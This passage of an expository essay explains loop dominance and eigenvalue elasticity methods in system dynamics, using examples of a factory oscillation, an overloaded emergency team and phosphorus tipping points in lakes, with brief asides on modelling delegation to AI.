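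Forrester started with the individual links. A link's elasticity is the sum of the elasticities of all the loops that pass through it, so a modeller who knows the link elasticities should be able to calculate the loop elasticities. This works in the factory. The link from production to inventory belongs only to the inventory loop, and the frequency's elasticity to that link is 0.57. The link from workforce back to hiring belongs only to the workforce loop, and its elasticity is −0.14. The link from hiring to workforce belongs to both loops, and its elasticity is 0.43, the sum of the two.

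In larger models, loops soon outnumber links, so there are more unknown loop elasticities than equations and no unique solution. *Feedback loop gains and system behavior* (Kampmann, 1996) solved this problem by proving that only some of the loops are independent. If every variable in a system influences every other, directly or indirectly, a system with N links and n variables has N − n + 1 independent loops. The factory can be drawn with five variables (workforce, production, inventory, desired workforce and hiring) and six links, which gives 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 independent loops. Inserting an extra variable in the middle of a link adds one variable and one link, so the number of independent loops stays the same.

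*Observations on the shortest independent loop set algorithm* (Huang, Howley and Duggan, 2012) uses a small model to show why some loops are redundant. Three people each adjust their own goal partly in response to the goals of the other two. The model has 11 loops, including one between each pair of people and two that pass through all three in opposite directions. Together, the two three-person loops use the same links, the same number of times, as the three loops between pairs. The gains of any four of these five loops therefore determine the gain of the fifth. This is consistent with Kampmann's formula, which gives 10 independent loops for a model with 18 links and 9 variables.

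Counting only independent loops can greatly reduce their number. In *Loop Eigenvalue Elasticity Analysis*, Kampmann and Oliva (2005) examined Nathaniel Mass's 1970s model of economic cycles, which has only 17 stocks, and found 5,548 loops, of which 69 are independent.

But a modeller can usually choose an independent set in more than one way, and the choice affects the results. If a modeller of the three-person system leaves out one of the two loops that pass through everyone, the remaining loops take over its influence. Kampmann and Oliva therefore regard feedback loops as relative concepts and not as the basic building blocks of a system. This seriously qualifies any claim that a particular loop dominates a large model.

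To make the choice less arbitrary, Rogelio Oliva proposed the shortest independent loop set in 2004. The modeller considers only loops that connect their variables by the shortest available routes, starts with the shortest, and keeps adding the one that brings in the fewest new links. These loops tend to be easier to interpret, and the procedure became standard. Huang and colleagues found that it can miss independent loops. In the three-person model it finds nine of the ten, because a loop through all three people is never the shortest route between any two of them. With ten people who all respond to one another, it finds only 65 of 101. Firms that all watch one another's use of AI would form the same kind of network, so this flaw could affect models of competitive delegation. Middleton and Motamed (2024), in *A complete shortest independent loop set algorithm for model structure analysis*,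 found the missing loops by also allowing second-shortest routes.

Gonçalves describes a method he and two colleagues proposed in 2000 that avoids the choice. They write the equation for the eigenvalues in terms of the gains of all the loops, as in the factory, and calculate an elasticity for each loop. Kampmann and Oliva object that these elasticities describe changes nobody could make, because in a model with many overlapping loops it is impossible to strengthen one loop without affecting others.

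### From modes back to stocks

The factory's inventory and workforce oscillate together, but the eigenvalues do not show how large the oscillation is in each stock. The eigenvectors give a mode's relative size and timing in each stock. Inventory peaks about six months after the workforce and swings by 5.7 units for each worker in the workforce's swing. Raising the gain of the inventory loop by one percent lowers this ratio by half a percent, while the workforce loop does not affect it.

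Gonçalves argues that eigenvalue elasticities alone give too narrow a picture because they leave out the short-term effects of a change. When a link becomes stronger, its effect on a stock's path has two parts for each mode:

(change in eigenvector) + (eigenvector) × (change in eigenvalue) × time

The first part accounts for most of the difference soon after the change, but the second part grows with time and matters most in the long run.

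The loop by which managers update their expectations of demand has no influence on the frequency or damping of the waves, so the elasticities of the oscillation to it are zero. But if managers recognized the new level of demand immediately, inventory would fall only to 82 units instead of 76. A loop can therefore have zero elasticity for a system's main mode and still noticeably affect the severity of the first shortage. If a model of delegation included such a loop, the loop could be easy to overlook and still matter a great deal in the first few years.

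In nonlinear models, the modeller has to recalculate the eigenvectors along with the eigenvalues as the system's state changes. Software by Naumov and Oliva now automates this. Kampmann and Oliva wrote in their review that it was too early to judge how useful these methods would be, but they expected the most from combining eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

### A loop with no effect on the long wave

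Eigenvalue elasticities led to one of the field's clearest corrections of an accepted explanation. John Sterman had modelled the economic long wave, an investment cycle that lasts for decades. In his model, producers of machinery also need machinery, so when they expand they order from their own industry, which raises demand and leads them to order still more. Modellers believed that hoarding amplified the cycle further. When deliveries slow, firms order further ahead to protect themselves, which slows deliveries even more.

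Kampmann analyzed this model using 16 independent loops of its 36. Because the model is strongly nonlinear, he divided each cycle into four phases. The self-ordering loop drives rapid growth at first, but within two or three years producers are expanding as fast as they can, and the loop's gain falls almost to zero. Other reinforcing loops then sustain slower growth until capacity catches up with demand, after about six years. Self-ordering then works in reverse, and orders collapse. Finally, the balancing loop from depreciation dominates as machinery wears out with a time constant of about 20 years.

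The elasticities of the hoarding loop were negligible in every phase. To check this, Kampmann disabled the loop by fixing the delivery time that firms plan for at its normal value, and the simulated cycle hardly changed. He explains that hoarding is much weaker than self-ordering, and the two loops are never active together long enough for hoarding to catch up. At other times, the limits on ordering shut down both loops.

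Firms in the model do order ahead when deliveries slow down, so it is easy to see why people thought the hoarding loop mattered. Several of the loops that might accelerate delegation to AI are plausible in the same way. The loop in which people stop learning skills they expect AI to replace, for instance, might act so much more slowly than competition that it makes no difference to the outcome. A causal diagram shows that a loop exists but not how quickly it acts, so it cannot settle whether the loop matters.

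Kampmann also found that a balancing loop can make a system less stable. In the growth phase, overtime speeds up growth even though it belongs to a balancing loop. Overtime lets factories produce more, so they accumulate machinery faster, and orders in that phase depend on how much machinery they already have. A loop's sign therefore doesn't always show whether it will restrain a larger system.

### Five methods on the same factory

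Hayward and Roach applied five methods to the factory model. One is their own energy method, which uses ideas from mechanics to add up a loop's effects over a period of time. A stock has more energy the faster it is changing. External forces and reinforcing loops add energy to the stocks, and a balancing loop around a single stock removes it. A balancing loop that links two stocks transfers energy from one to the other.

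The table shows how each method describes the factory. The figures for month 7.5 come from solving the model with Hayward and Roach's parameters. They refer to the workforce, except for Loops That Matter, which covers the whole system.

| Method | What it measures | Outside influences | Result for the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop impact | Acceleration that a loop gives a stock, relative to the stock's speed | Counted | Month 7.5: inventory loop +0.20 a month, expected demand +0.12, workforce loop −0.25 |
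| Pathway participation | Each influence as a percentage of the total on a stock | Counted | Month 7.5: inventory loop 36%, expected demand 20%, workforce loop 44% |
| Loops That Matter | Each loop as a percentage of the total in the system | Left out | Month 7.5: inventory loop 45%, workforce loop 55% |
| Eigenvalue elasticity | Change in a mode when a loop becomes stronger | Left out | At all times: inventory loop has the larger effect on frequency, workforce loop sets damping |
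| Energy | Accumulated effect of a loop on the stocks | Counted | Whole run: 1.56 units enter through demand and 0.59 through expected demand, and the workforce loop removes all 2.15 |

The growth of the workforce is still accelerating in month 7.5, and three methods applied to the same numbers give different explanations. Under loop impact, the inventory loop is too weak to explain the acceleration alone, so it is jointly dominant with expected demand. The pathway method selects the largest influence that acts in the same direction as the acceleration, which is the inventory loop. In Loops That Matter, the workforce loop ranks first, because expected demand lies outside the feedback system and is excluded.

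The pathway methods and the eigenvalue analysis agree more over the cycle as a whole. The pathway methods attribute the turning points to the inventory loop and the slowing of growth and decline between them to the workforce loop. This matches the eigenvalue result that the inventory loop causes the oscillation and the workforce loop damps it. But under the pathway methods, dominance alternates between the loops several times per cycle, whereas the elasticities stay constant, like the factory's structure.

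Eigenvalue elasticity analysis gives a loop one number for each mode, whereas Loops That Matter gives it a single score. Hayward and Roach show what a single score leaves out by testing a system in which two loops act on each of two stocks. Loop impact again links every turning point to the loop that connects the stocks. Loops That Matter combines the two stocks into one pattern and so misses this link, but it shows which loop has the most effect on the system as a whole.

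The methods disagree more in a standard epidemic model. Infections spread through a reinforcing loop. Two balancing loops counter it: the susceptible loop, which slows the spread as fewer people remain susceptible, and the recovery loop, which removes infected people as they recover. Measured by loop impact, the susceptible loop turns the epidemic around and the recovery loop dominates the decline. In the eigenvalue analysis, the recovery loop plays a larger part in the second half, and a different loop dominates each of the two modes in the final phase. Hayward and Roach conclude that none of the methods is wrong, because they are used to answer different questions.

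If firms delegated more mainly because AI was getting cheaper, ranking loops by eigenvalue elasticity or by Loops That Matter would not show that cause.

### Cancelling loops, sharp corners and chaos

Some loops in a model's equations have no effect on its behavior. Kampmann and Oliva found two such loops in a model of an industry that depends on a limited supply of water. Growth in this model depends on the ratio of water consumed to water demanded. A larger industry demands more water, which lowers the ratio and forms a balancing loop. It also consumes more water, which raises the ratio and forms a reinforcing loop. The two effects cancel exactly because the modellers calculated consumption by multiplying demand by a factor for the availability of water, so demand drops out of the ratio.

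Yet both loops had a large calculated influence once water ran short. The analysis measures what would happen if one loop became stronger while the other stayed the same, which can never happen in this model. Kampmann and Oliva call these "phantom loops". They might also appear in a model of delegation that used a ratio such as errors found per task delegated and made the number of errors proportional to the number of tasks. The modeller can find them only by checking the equations.

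Apart from this, the elasticities and the pathway method gave much the same results for the water model. Both identified the construction of new industry as the driver of early growth. The elasticities also showed that demolition was lowering the growth rate, which the search for the strongest path does not show.

Eigenvalue analysis also requires smooth equations, because linearization relies on their slopes. Many system dynamics models contain hand-drawn curves made of straight segments, or rules such as taking the smaller of two numbers. These have corners where the slope jumps and an eigenvalue can change abruptly. Kampmann and Oliva had to replace the hand-drawn curves in the water model with smooth formulas before they could analyze it. A rule that firms delegate a task as soon as AI becomes cheaper than a worker would create a corner at the point of greatest interest.

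Calculating an elasticity also requires dividing by the eigenvalue, so the elasticity becomes extremely large as the eigenvalue approaches zero, which often happens near a tipping point. Modellers can avoid this by using loop influence, which omits the division but depends on the unit of time. Numerically unstable calculations can also produce meaningless elasticities, and two modes with equal eigenvalues are hard to tell apart.

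The method did not help with the chaotic model that meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963. This system spirals outward around one point, then jumps to circling another. The eigenvalues changed greatly during every circuit, although Kampmann and Oliva had expected them to stay roughly constant while the spiral widened. The real parts switched between positive and negative even as the oscillations kept growing.

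Kampmann and Oliva think the method is most useful for systems that oscillate near a stable equilibrium, like the factory, where it can quickly identify the important loops even in large models. For systems that pass through a single transition, they see no obvious advantage over the pathway method, and the modeller has to divide the transition into phases. A shift to widespread delegation would probably be such a transition. Kampmann and Oliva suggest using small-change analysis to select the loops that look important and then testing those loops by experiment, as Kampmann did when he disabled hoarding.

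## An overloaded organization: when a stabilizing loop turns reinforcing

Both loops in the factory model remain balancing however far the inventory falls. In an organization that handles emergencies, a single loop can at first slow the growth of the workload and later speed it up. Rudolph and Repenning (2002) modelled this change in *Disaster Dynamics* to explain how a run of minor problems can end in catastrophe.

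Rudolph and Repenning started from the collision of two Boeing 747s at Tenerife airport in 1977, which killed 583 people. The crew of the KLM plane had to cope with a diversion from another airport, a limit on their working hours, narrow runways, drifting cloud and garbled messages from the control tower. None of these problems was especially unusual, but as they accumulated, the crew communicated less and less clearly. The captain then began his takeoff without clearance while the other plane was still on the runway. Rudolph and Repenning think researchers had focused on the unfamiliar events in such disasters and neglected the number of familiar ones.

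### How a backlog slows its own resolution

The main stock in the model is the backlog of unresolved interruptions. An interruption is an unexpected event from outside that keeps people from finishing a task or plan. Rudolph and Repenning include only interruptions that people know how to deal with, and they measure each by the number of mental steps it takes to resolve. For an air traffic controller, a plane with a serious mechanical fault therefore adds more to the backlog than a routine arrival does. The equations are

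change in backlog per minute = arrival rate − resolution rate

stress = (backlog ÷ desired resolution time) ÷ normal resolution rate

resolution rate = normal resolution rate × effect of stress

A crew normally resolves 10 interruptions a minute. If it wants to clear a backlog of 20 within one minute, it has to work at twice that rate, so stress is 2.

As stress increases, performance first rises and then falls. Moderate pressure makes people work faster, but under heavy pressure they lose track of what is outstanding, fixate on one interpretation of the situation and make mistakes. An interruption that someone handles wrongly stays in the backlog and keeps causing stress, so poor performance raises stress and closes the loop. This does not happen in laboratory experiments, because the experimenter sets the level of stress.

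The hump-shaped curve is known as the Yerkes-Dodson law, after a 1908 experiment in which Yerkes and Dodson gave mice electric shocks of different strengths in a maze. Critics doubt that it applies as widely as psychologists have assumed. Rudolph and Repenning reply that studies that fail to find a hump often examine stress over weeks or months, while studies of tasks under severe time pressure tend to find one. Hospital data support the rising side of the curve. *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* reports that workers who transport patients took 30 seconds less per trip when their load rose by 20 percent. But this result is not evidence for the falling side, which a collapse depends on.

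A team that checks AI systems' work could build up a similar backlog, but two of the model's assumptions might not hold for it. Rudolph and Repenning assume that people cannot safely ignore an interruption and that they discover errors immediately. Reviewers under pressure might approve work without reading it, which would keep their backlog short while letting errors through, and the model would not capture this problem.

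### Bursts and runs of bad luck

Rudolph and Repenning tested the model by starting it in equilibrium, with interruptions arriving as fast as people resolved them, and then raising the arrival rate for a single minute. When they doubled it, the backlog jumped, people worked faster, and the system returned to normal. When they raised it by 120 percent, people also worked faster at first, but the resolution rate then fell below the arrival rate, and the backlog grew without limit long after the extra interruptions had stopped. Further tests showed that an arbitrarily small difference in the size of the burst can determine whether the system recovers or collapses.

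They then let the arrival rate vary at random around an average of 10 a minute. With a standard deviation of 1, the system coped. With a standard deviation of 2, it worked normally until a cluster of arrivals around minute 60 pushed it into collapse within a few minutes.

To check that this result did not depend on one particular sequence, they ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation. Average survival time fell steeply as variation increased. At the lowest level, some runs lasted 15,000 minutes and others only 78, so a long record of coping is weak evidence that an organization is safe.

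### The top of the hump and the tipping point

The collapse is easiest to understand on a graph with the backlog on the horizontal axis. The resolution rate forms a hump, and the arrival rate is a horizontal line because it does not depend on the backlog. The backlog shrinks where the hump is above the line, because people resolve interruptions faster than they arrive, and grows where the hump is below it.

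The table uses a curve chosen for easy arithmetic instead of Rudolph and Repenning's own. With a backlog of B interruptions, people resolve 2B − B²/20 a minute, a rate that falls to zero at a backlog of 40. New interruptions arrive at 15 a minute. The last column gives the slope of the net flow, which is how much one more interruption in the backlog changes the backlog's growth rate.

| Backlog | Resolved per minute | Change in backlog per minute | Slope of net flow |
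|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.75 | +6.25 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 15 | 18.75 | −3.75 | −0.5 |
| 20 | 20 | −5 | 0 |
| 25 | 18.75 | −3.75 | +0.5 |
| 30 | 15 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 35 | 8.75 | +6.25 | +1.5 |

The line crosses the hump at backlogs of 10 and 30. The crossing at 10 is a stable equilibrium because people work faster when the backlog rises slightly and slow down when it falls slightly. The crossing at 30 is unstable because people slow down if there is one more interruption, so the backlog grows, and speed up if there is one fewer, so it shrinks. A backlog of 30 is therefore the tipping point and the basin boundary.

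Dominance shifts earlier, at the top of the hump, where the backlog is 20. Below that point, balancing feedback dominates because an extra interruption speeds up resolution, while above it the interruption slows resolution and reinforcing feedback dominates. Rudolph and Repenning draw these as two loops, but both follow the same chain from backlog to stress to resolution rate and back. The loop changes sign because more stress stops raising the resolution rate and starts lowering it.

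Between 20 and 30, therefore, the reinforcing loop dominates and the backlog still shrinks. Rudolph and Repenning call the loop a virtuous cycle in this range, because fewer interruptions reduce stress and less stress speeds up resolution. Above 30 the same loop becomes a vicious cycle. Hayward separates loop dominance from the direction of change, writing R+ when reinforcing feedback dominates a growing stock and R− when it dominates a shrinking one.

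A small difference in the size of a one-minute burst may separate recovery from collapse. If the burst raises the arrival rate by 150 percent, the backlog in this example reaches about 29 by the end of the minute, well past the dominance shift, but returns to 11 within six minutes. If it raises the rate by 160 percent, the backlog reaches almost 31, then climbs to 40 within another two and a half minutes, by which point nobody is resolving anything.

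Rudolph and Repenning suggest that managers could watch for the resolution rate starting to fall after rising together with the backlog. This would detect the top of the hump, and so the dominance shift. In the example, the larger burst would trigger the warning only about half a minute before the tipping point. The smaller burst would also trigger it, although the team recovers from that burst without help.

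People who heed the warning can still make things worse if they step back to rethink the situation. Researchers often recommend this for unfamiliar problems, but it takes time and lowers the resolution rate while interruptions keep arriving. Rudolph and Repenning prefer rules set in advance and followed without debate, such as a fixed turnaround time for climbers on Everest. Another remedy is to reduce the load. They describe an aircraft carrier crew that had several damaged planes waiting to land and sent one to a mainland airfield. That plane ran out of fuel and crashed after its pilots ejected, but the others landed safely.

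Reducing the load also raises the tipping point. If the arrival rate in the example falls from 15 to 10 a minute, the tipping point rises from 30 to 34, and a team with a backlog of 33 recovers instead of collapsing. A higher arrival rate lowers the tipping point. At 19.2 arrivals a minute, the stable backlog is 16 and the tipping point is 24, so a small burst is enough to cause a collapse. At 20, the line only touches the top of the hump, and the stable equilibrium and the tipping point merge in a bifurcation. This is the only arrival rate at which the tipping point and the dominance shift coincide. Above 20, the backlog grows from any starting point.

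### Any model with one stock

The same reasoning applies to every model with a single stock and a smooth net flow. Let x be the stock and f(x) its net flow. Under Richardson's definition, dominance shifts where the slope f′(x) changes sign. The stock is at equilibrium at any value x* where f(x*) = 0, and close to that value

net flow ≈ f′(x*) × (x − x*)

If the slope is negative, a stock above x* shrinks and a stock below it grows, so the stock returns to x*. If the slope is positive, the stock moves away from x*, and x* is a tipping point. A tipping point therefore requires both a net flow of zero and a positive slope, and loop dominance concerns only the slope.

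A dominance shift lies between any stable equilibrium and a neighboring tipping point, because the slope is negative at the equilibrium and positive at the tipping point and must pass through zero between them. This is why Richardson's whales could pass the dominance shift and still recover. Reinforcing loops must dominate at a tipping point, but their dominance does not prove that the stock has passed one.

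There may be no tipping point. Rudolph and Repenning write that their system has one as long as mounting stress eventually lowers performance, but performance also has to fall below the arrival rate. Suppose the resolution rate in the example fell from 20 to 16 a minute as stress rose, then stayed there. Reinforcing feedback would dominate for a while on the falling side of the curve, but the team would still clear its backlog from any starting point because only 15 interruptions arrive each minute. Extra staff or better procedures could remove the tipping point in this way if they kept worst-case performance above the arrival rate.

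A tipping point can also exist without any shift in dominance. Hayward analyzes a stock that grows in proportion to its size and loses a constant amount, such as a savings account with fixed withdrawals. With 5 percent annual interest and $5,000 in annual withdrawals, the balance grows if it starts above $100,000 and shrinks if it starts below. The interest loop is the only loop, so it dominates on both sides, and looking only for a change in dominance would miss the tipping point.

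The sign of one slope isn't enough to analyze a model with more than one stock, such as one in which a person's skill and reliance on AI change together. Even Rudolph and Repenning's model includes a short delay before people notice changes in the backlog. This delay acts as a second stock and explains why the backlog briefly fell below its normal level after the smaller burst.

### When a dominance shift marks the loss of resilience

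Some researchers treat the two thresholds as one. Bueno (2009), in *A practical procedure for assessing resilience of social-ecological system*, defines a resilient system as one that keeps its capacity to resist disruptive change. The system loses resilience when it crosses a tipping point where loop dominance shifts and a reinforcing loop begins to push it away from equilibrium. By this definition, the dominance shift is also the point where the system starts to collapse. Bueno (2012), in *Assessing the resilience of small socio-ecological systems*, also assesses resilience by the dominant polarity of feedback.

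Bueno's example is an irrigation system. Farmers pay for maintenance out of the profits left after household expenses, but never more than is needed to offset wear. In a drought, their profits may fall too low to cover the full cost. The canals and equipment then deteriorate, the farmers get less water and smaller harvests, and they can afford even less maintenance. Bueno calls this loop the "death spiral".

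In the simulation, rainfall drops permanently by 10 percent in year 20. Bueno applied Ford's test of switching off a loop and found that the death spiral dominates from year 25. In separate runs with temporary droughts, the system recovered from droughts of three or four years but collapsed after five. The dominance shift and the point of no return therefore occur at about the same time.

They coincide because of the rule for maintenance. While farmers can pay in full, maintenance exactly offsets wear, so the net flow is zero whatever the condition of the equipment. Once they cannot, the net flow turns negative and the reinforcing loop takes over at the same moment. With a given water supply, the equipment therefore never recovers while the reinforcing loop dominates. In the overload example, the hump is smooth, and the backlog can still shrink while the reinforcing loop dominates. Under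 Bueno's definition, a team with a backlog of 25 would have lost its resilience, although its backlog is shrinking by almost four interruptions a minute.

Whether the readings agree in a smooth model depends on what moves the system. *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?* (van Nes, Arani and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes a change in conditions from a change in the system's state. If the arrival rate rises slowly, the backlog stays near its stable level, which climbs toward the top of the hump. Dominance shifts just as that stable level disappears, so Bueno's reading is correct. But if a burst of arrivals raises the backlog while the normal arrival rate stays the same, dominance shifts before the tipping point, and the team may still recover.

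van Nes and colleagues would rather keep the term broad, and apply it wherever accelerating change caused by positive feedback drives a system to a new state. The destination is essential to this definition. A backlog that falls from 29 also shrinks faster and faster at first because of reinforcing feedback, but it ends up where it started. Abrams and colleagues exclude this case too, because they require the change to persist as well as to amplify itself.

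## A lake that turns turbid: loop dominance tested on a known tipping point

Shallow lakes are a good test for loop dominance analysis because ecologists know a lot about their tipping points. A lake can stay clear for decades while phosphorus from fertilizer and sewage builds up, then turn green and murky within a few years. Cutting phosphorus to its earlier level often doesn't clear the water. If loop dominance analysis can locate thresholds, it should locate this one and identify the loops that cause it.

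### Plants, mud and hysteresis

In clear water, sunlight reaches the bottom and plants grow there. The plants take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, give the tiny animals that eat algae a place to hide from fish, and keep waves from stirring up mud. This keeps the water clear, so more plants can grow. This reinforcing loop also works in reverse. If algae shade the plants, some of them die, the water becomes murkier, and more plants die.

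A second reinforcing loop involves the sediment. Dead algae sink, and the bacteria that decompose them use up the oxygen near the bottom. Without oxygen, the sediment releases phosphorus that settled there over many years, which feeds more algae. This process, called phosphorus recycling, can keep a lake turbid long after farmers have stopped using too much fertilizer.

A lake with the same inflow of phosphorus can therefore be clear or turbid, depending on its history. This is called hysteresis. To clear the lake, people have to cut phosphorus well below the level at which the water turned turbid.

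### Two loops in Lake Mendota

Abram and Dyke (2018), in *Structural Loop Analysis of Complex Ecological Systems*, applied eigenvalue elasticity analysis to a model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin that Stephen Carpenter published in 2005. The model tracks phosphorus in the surrounding soil (U), the water (P) and the sediment (M), in grams per square meter of lake. The equation for the water is

change in P per year = cU − 0.85P + 0.019M × P⁸/(2.4⁸ + P⁸)

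The first term is runoff from the soil, and the second is the phosphorus that settles to the bottom or flows out of the lake. The third is recycling, which is close to zero when the water contains little phosphorus and rises steeply as P approaches 2.4. The model has no plants, so it can test only the recycling loop.

Two loops act directly on the phosphorus in the water. The outflow loop is balancing, because more phosphorus leaves when there is more of it in the water, and its gain is always −0.85 a year. The recycling loop's gain depends on how steep the recycling curve is. The table gives both gains, calculated from the equation with 250 grams of phosphorus per square meter in the sediment, roughly the amount when the lake flips.

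| Phosphorus in water (g/m²) | Recycling loop | Outflow loop | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.03 | −0.85 | −0.82 |
| 1.4 | +0.35 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| 1.6 | +0.86 | −0.85 | +0.01 |
| 1.8 | +1.75 | −0.85 | +0.90 |
| 2.4 | +3.96 | −0.85 | +3.11 |
| 4.0 | +0.15 | −0.85 | −0.70 |

Soil and sediment change so slowly that the sum is close to the eigenvalue that governs the water. The sum turns positive when the recycling loop is stronger than the outflow loop.

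### Before, during and after the flip

From year 200 to 250 of the simulation, farmers bring in far more phosphorus than their crops remove. After that, the two amounts balance. The lake stays clear for another two centuries, then flips to a turbid state because the soil keeps leaking phosphorus and the sediment keeps accumulating it.

In *An Evaluation of Structural Loop Analysis on Dynamic Models*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, Abram (2018) calculated the eigenvalues and each loop's influence on them for every year. Until year 442, all three eigenvalues were negative and the outflow loop had the most influence on the water, although the influence of recycling was growing exponentially. The water's eigenvalue turned positive in year 442, and phosphorus in the water began to rise sharply around year 453. The influence of recycling peaked during the flip and then fell almost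 to zero, and the outflow loop dominated the turbid lake as it had the clear one.

This last result could mislead, because recycling keeps the lake turbid. At 4 grams, recycling is already near its maximum rate, so a little more phosphorus in the water releases hardly any more from the sediment. The loop's gain is therefore small, even though recycling supplies about four times as much phosphorus as runoff does.

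Abram and Dyke write that the dominance of loops builds "decades prior to the actual collapse". That fairly describes the slow growth in recycling's influence, but the eigenvalue changed sign only about eleven years before the flip, and even that gives little warning. As in the overload model, the stable state eventually merges with the tipping point and disappears. Because the water responds with a delay, it is still close to the clear state at that point and moves away slowly at first. An approximate calculation from the model's equations puts the disappearance about eight years before the eigenvalue turned positive. By year 442, the lake would therefore have turned turbid even if runoff and sediment had stayed the same.

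Abram and Dyke had suggested in a 2016 conference abstract, *Towards the use of Structural Loop Analysis to Study System Behaviour*, that the method could serve as an early warning signal. Abram's thesis rejects this because the method shows which loops are changing a system but not what the change will lead to.

Abram also simulated a recovery by cutting the phosphorus that enters the soil from sources other than farming to its level before settlement, starting in year 1000. The eigenvalue turned positive again in year 2049, and the influence of recycling peaked in 2061, as the water began to clear. The recycling loop therefore drives the recovery too, because less phosphorus in the water now means less recycling. According to the soil equation, runoff had by then fallen to about 0.5 grams per square meter a year, less than half its rate when the lake turned turbid. Recovery took so long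 because the sediment first had to lose most of its phosphorus. With 250 grams in the sediment, recycling alone would keep the water at about 5.6 grams.

### The same ranking with and without a flip

Abram tested whether changes to the model would alter the ranking of the loops. Raising the phosphorus that leaves the land in farm products from 18.6 to 19 grams per square meter a year delayed the flip by 200 years. Raising it to 19.2, an increase of only 3 percent, prevented the flip throughout a 10,000-year simulation. The outflow and recycling loops remained the two most influential in both cases, as they did even when Abram cut some of the parameters in the recycling loop to a tenth of their normal values.

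The most influential loops are therefore the same in a lake that flips and one that never does. In the lake that stayed clear, the influence of the recycling loop leveled off before it overtook that of the outflow loop. A modeller has to compare the sizes of the two influences as well as rank the loops.

The equations suggest that these two loops are not phantom loops that cancel out, as Abram wonders they might be, even though their influences are sometimes equal and opposite. Dredging the sediment would weaken recycling without affecting the outflow, so each loop can change on its own, and the point where they balance is the threshold.

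The model was most sensitive to the amounts of phosphorus that farms bring in and send out. Neither belongs to a feedback loop, so the loop analysis does not rank them. Abram concludes that finding the dominant loop does not necessarily reveal the best place to intervene. Lake managers have intervened outside the loops, by limiting nutrient runoff at Lake Erhai in China, and inside them, by dredging up the sediment that fed the recycling loop at Lake Trehörningen in Sweden.

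A coral reef model built by van de Leemput and colleagues gave a different result. In it, several weak feedback loops together create two stable states, although none can do so alone. Abram found that these loops had little direct influence on the reef's behavior but amplified the influence of every other loop. A modeller looking for one dominant loop would miss the cause of the hysteresis. The same could happen in a model of delegation if competition, loss of skill and weaker oversight were each too weak to produce a tipping point alone.

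### Larger models

To test the method on larger models, Abram extended the lake model twice. The first version added a government that restricts farm phosphorus when the water contains too much of it. This one extra loop made the lake alternate between clear and turbid, because the government relaxes its rules once the water clears. Recycling still dominated the flips, but the loops that mattered for another of the three eigenvalues changed completely.

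The second version added a growing human population, migration, algae and the animals that eat them, bringing the model to seven stocks and 17 loops. A full analysis would have required 31 graphs, compared with eight for the original model. Different eigenvalues gave different dominant loops, and at least one eigenvalue was positive even between flips, so a positive eigenvalue was no longer specific to tipping points.

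Abram then tried an existing model of water use in the Chinese city of Yulin, with 19 stocks and 25 loops. The software could not handle the model's if-then rules, which are also common in models of human choice, so Abram had to rewrite them as curves. Sixteen of the stocks had no feedback connection to the rest of the model, so the analysis could explain the behavior of only three.

Abram recommends the method mainly for models with no more than 13 stocks and two or three loops per stock. The software can analyze larger models, but the results may be as hard to understand as the models themselves.

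### Lake Erhai before 2001

Abram knew every equation in the lake models, whereas Wang, Dearing and Langdon (2022), in *Critical Transitions in Lake Ecosystem State May Be Driven by Coupled Feedback*, tried to reconstruct the loops of a real lake from records. Erhai, a lake of about 256 square kilometers in Yunnan Province, turned turbid between 2001 and 2003. A white disk lowered into the water was visible to a depth of about 3.5 meters before the change and about 1.7 meters after it. The lake had stayed clear until phosphorus passed roughly 0.030 milligrams per liter. In 2008, phosphorus fell to 0.018 milligrams per liter, but the water did not clear, which is evidence of hysteresis.

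Wang and colleagues proposed four reinforcing loops. In three of them, plants keep the water clear by absorbing nutrients, by sheltering the animals that eat algae, or by protecting the mud from waves. The fourth is phosphorus recycling. They gathered monitoring data on water clarity, phosphorus, algae, fish catches, fertilizer and weather, along with surveys of how deep the plants grew. For earlier decades and for conditions near the bottom, they used sediment cores. For example, they estimated how much oxygen the deep water had contained from the number of fossil heads of midge larvae.

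They used correlations rather than a simulation model, assuming that the variables in a strong loop would be significantly correlated over time. From 1992 to 2013, clearer water went with fewer algae (a correlation of −0.90) and more plants (0.69), as expected if the plant loops were strong. Wind had almost no correlation with clarity, which counts against the loop through waves. The animals that eat algae were more numerous when there were more algae, the opposite of what the sheltering loop would produce. This left the plant loop through nutrients as the strongest candidate over the long term.

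The evidence for recycling was mixed. Algae correlated positively with organic matter in the sediment (0.98), and signs of low oxygen correlated with signs of phosphorus release. But the estimated release had no significant correlation with phosphorus in the water. Between 1993 and 2003, the indicator of release rose by 37.5 percent while phosphorus in the water roughly doubled, so Wang and colleagues infer that most of it came from other sources.

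They conclude that the two loops together made the lake flip sooner. As the water became murkier, the plant loop went into reverse and plants disappeared. Recycling strengthened from about 1998, and the two loops reinforced each other because both pass through algae. The order of events fits this account. Oxygen near the bottom was falling by 1996, phosphorus in the water rose by half in 1998–1999, and the water turned turbid from 2001.

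This account is plausible, but the correlations do not measure how strong each loop was, as gains would. Two variables may be correlated because both respond to something else, and fertilizer use was also strongly correlated with algae (0.78). The analysis of the flip itself covers only 2000 to 2004. With five annual values, a correlation has to exceed about 0.96 to pass the researchers' significance test, and almost none did. The conclusion that recycling carried the lake across the tipping point therefore rests mainly on the sequence of events.

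### Warning signs that need no model

Statistical early-warning indicators can be used without identifying the loops. They rely on critical slowing down, which means that a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches certain tipping points. The eigenvalue gives the speed of recovery. In the Lake Mendota model, with the sediment as in the table, a small disturbance shrinks by 56 percent in a year when the water contains 1 gram of phosphorus per square meter, by 39 percent at 1.4 grams, and hardly at all close to 1.6 grams.

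Slow recovery leaves two traces in the data. Each measurement becomes more like the previous one, which raises the autocorrelation. Disturbances also pile up before the earlier ones have faded, so the variance rises. In the simplest case, with random disturbances of constant size, the variance is

(strength of disturbances)² ÷ (2 × speed of recovery)

If the speed of recovery falls from 0.8 to 0.1 a year, the variance becomes eight times as large. Loop analysis tracks the weakening of the balancing feedback through the equations, while these indicators track it through its effects.

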